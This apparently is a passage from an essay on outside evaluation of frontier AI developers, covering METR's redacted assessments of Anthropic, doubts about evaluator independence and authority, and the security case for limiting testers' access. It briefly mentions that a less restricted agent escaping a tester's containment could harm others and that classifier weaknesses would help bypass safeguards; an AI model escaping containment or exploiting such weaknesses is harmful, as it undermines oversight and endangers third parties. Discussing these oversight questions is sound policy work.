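METR's experience with redactions has varied. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report with five redactions and judged that publishing the redacted passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found no redactions important to its conclusions other than those it noted.

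In November the redactions mattered much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms for this report let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could at least disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

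The assessment took much longer than a typical outside test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had about two and a half full-time people working on it over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them are too close to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

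The most serious objection seems to be that outside validators lack authority. Effective challenge in a bank requires reviewers who can get a model changed, and a bank supervisor's power comes from law. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing its findings, but it can't stop a release. Its work is still useful because it can find a badly matched challenger or a misread test, but comparing it with bank examiners overstates its power.

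Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That money could fund a larger team that runs more tests, but a joint investment of that size makes it harder to show that the evaluator is independent.

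A new Illinois law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the auditors will test less restricted models.

### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons not to give every tester full access. A malicious employee of a testing company could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and a list of weaknesses in its classifiers would help people get past them. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers might carry technical knowledge from one to another. Arranging access also takes staff away from other work, and a model may change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer describe the version released. The incidents at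 outside testers in 2026 raise the further concern that a less restricted agent can harm others if the tester fails to contain it.

Developers can manage much of this by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts, recording what testers do, or having them work on site. METR (2026) describes similar precautions on the tester's side. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can query it or see its outputs, and everyone at METR refers to it by an animal code name. Other techniques could let testers run computations on a model without seeing its weights, but Charnock and colleagues think these need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

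Secrets are harder to deal with when they are themselves the evidence. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, explains that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

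That is a reasonable argument for hiding training methods, especially if publishing them would speed up a race that Anthropic wants to slow, but a poor one for hiding how a challenger differs from the production model. Outsiders need the snapshot's date, the number of refusals and the two versions' scores on harmless tasks to judge whether the comparison was fair, and a rival would learn very little from them.
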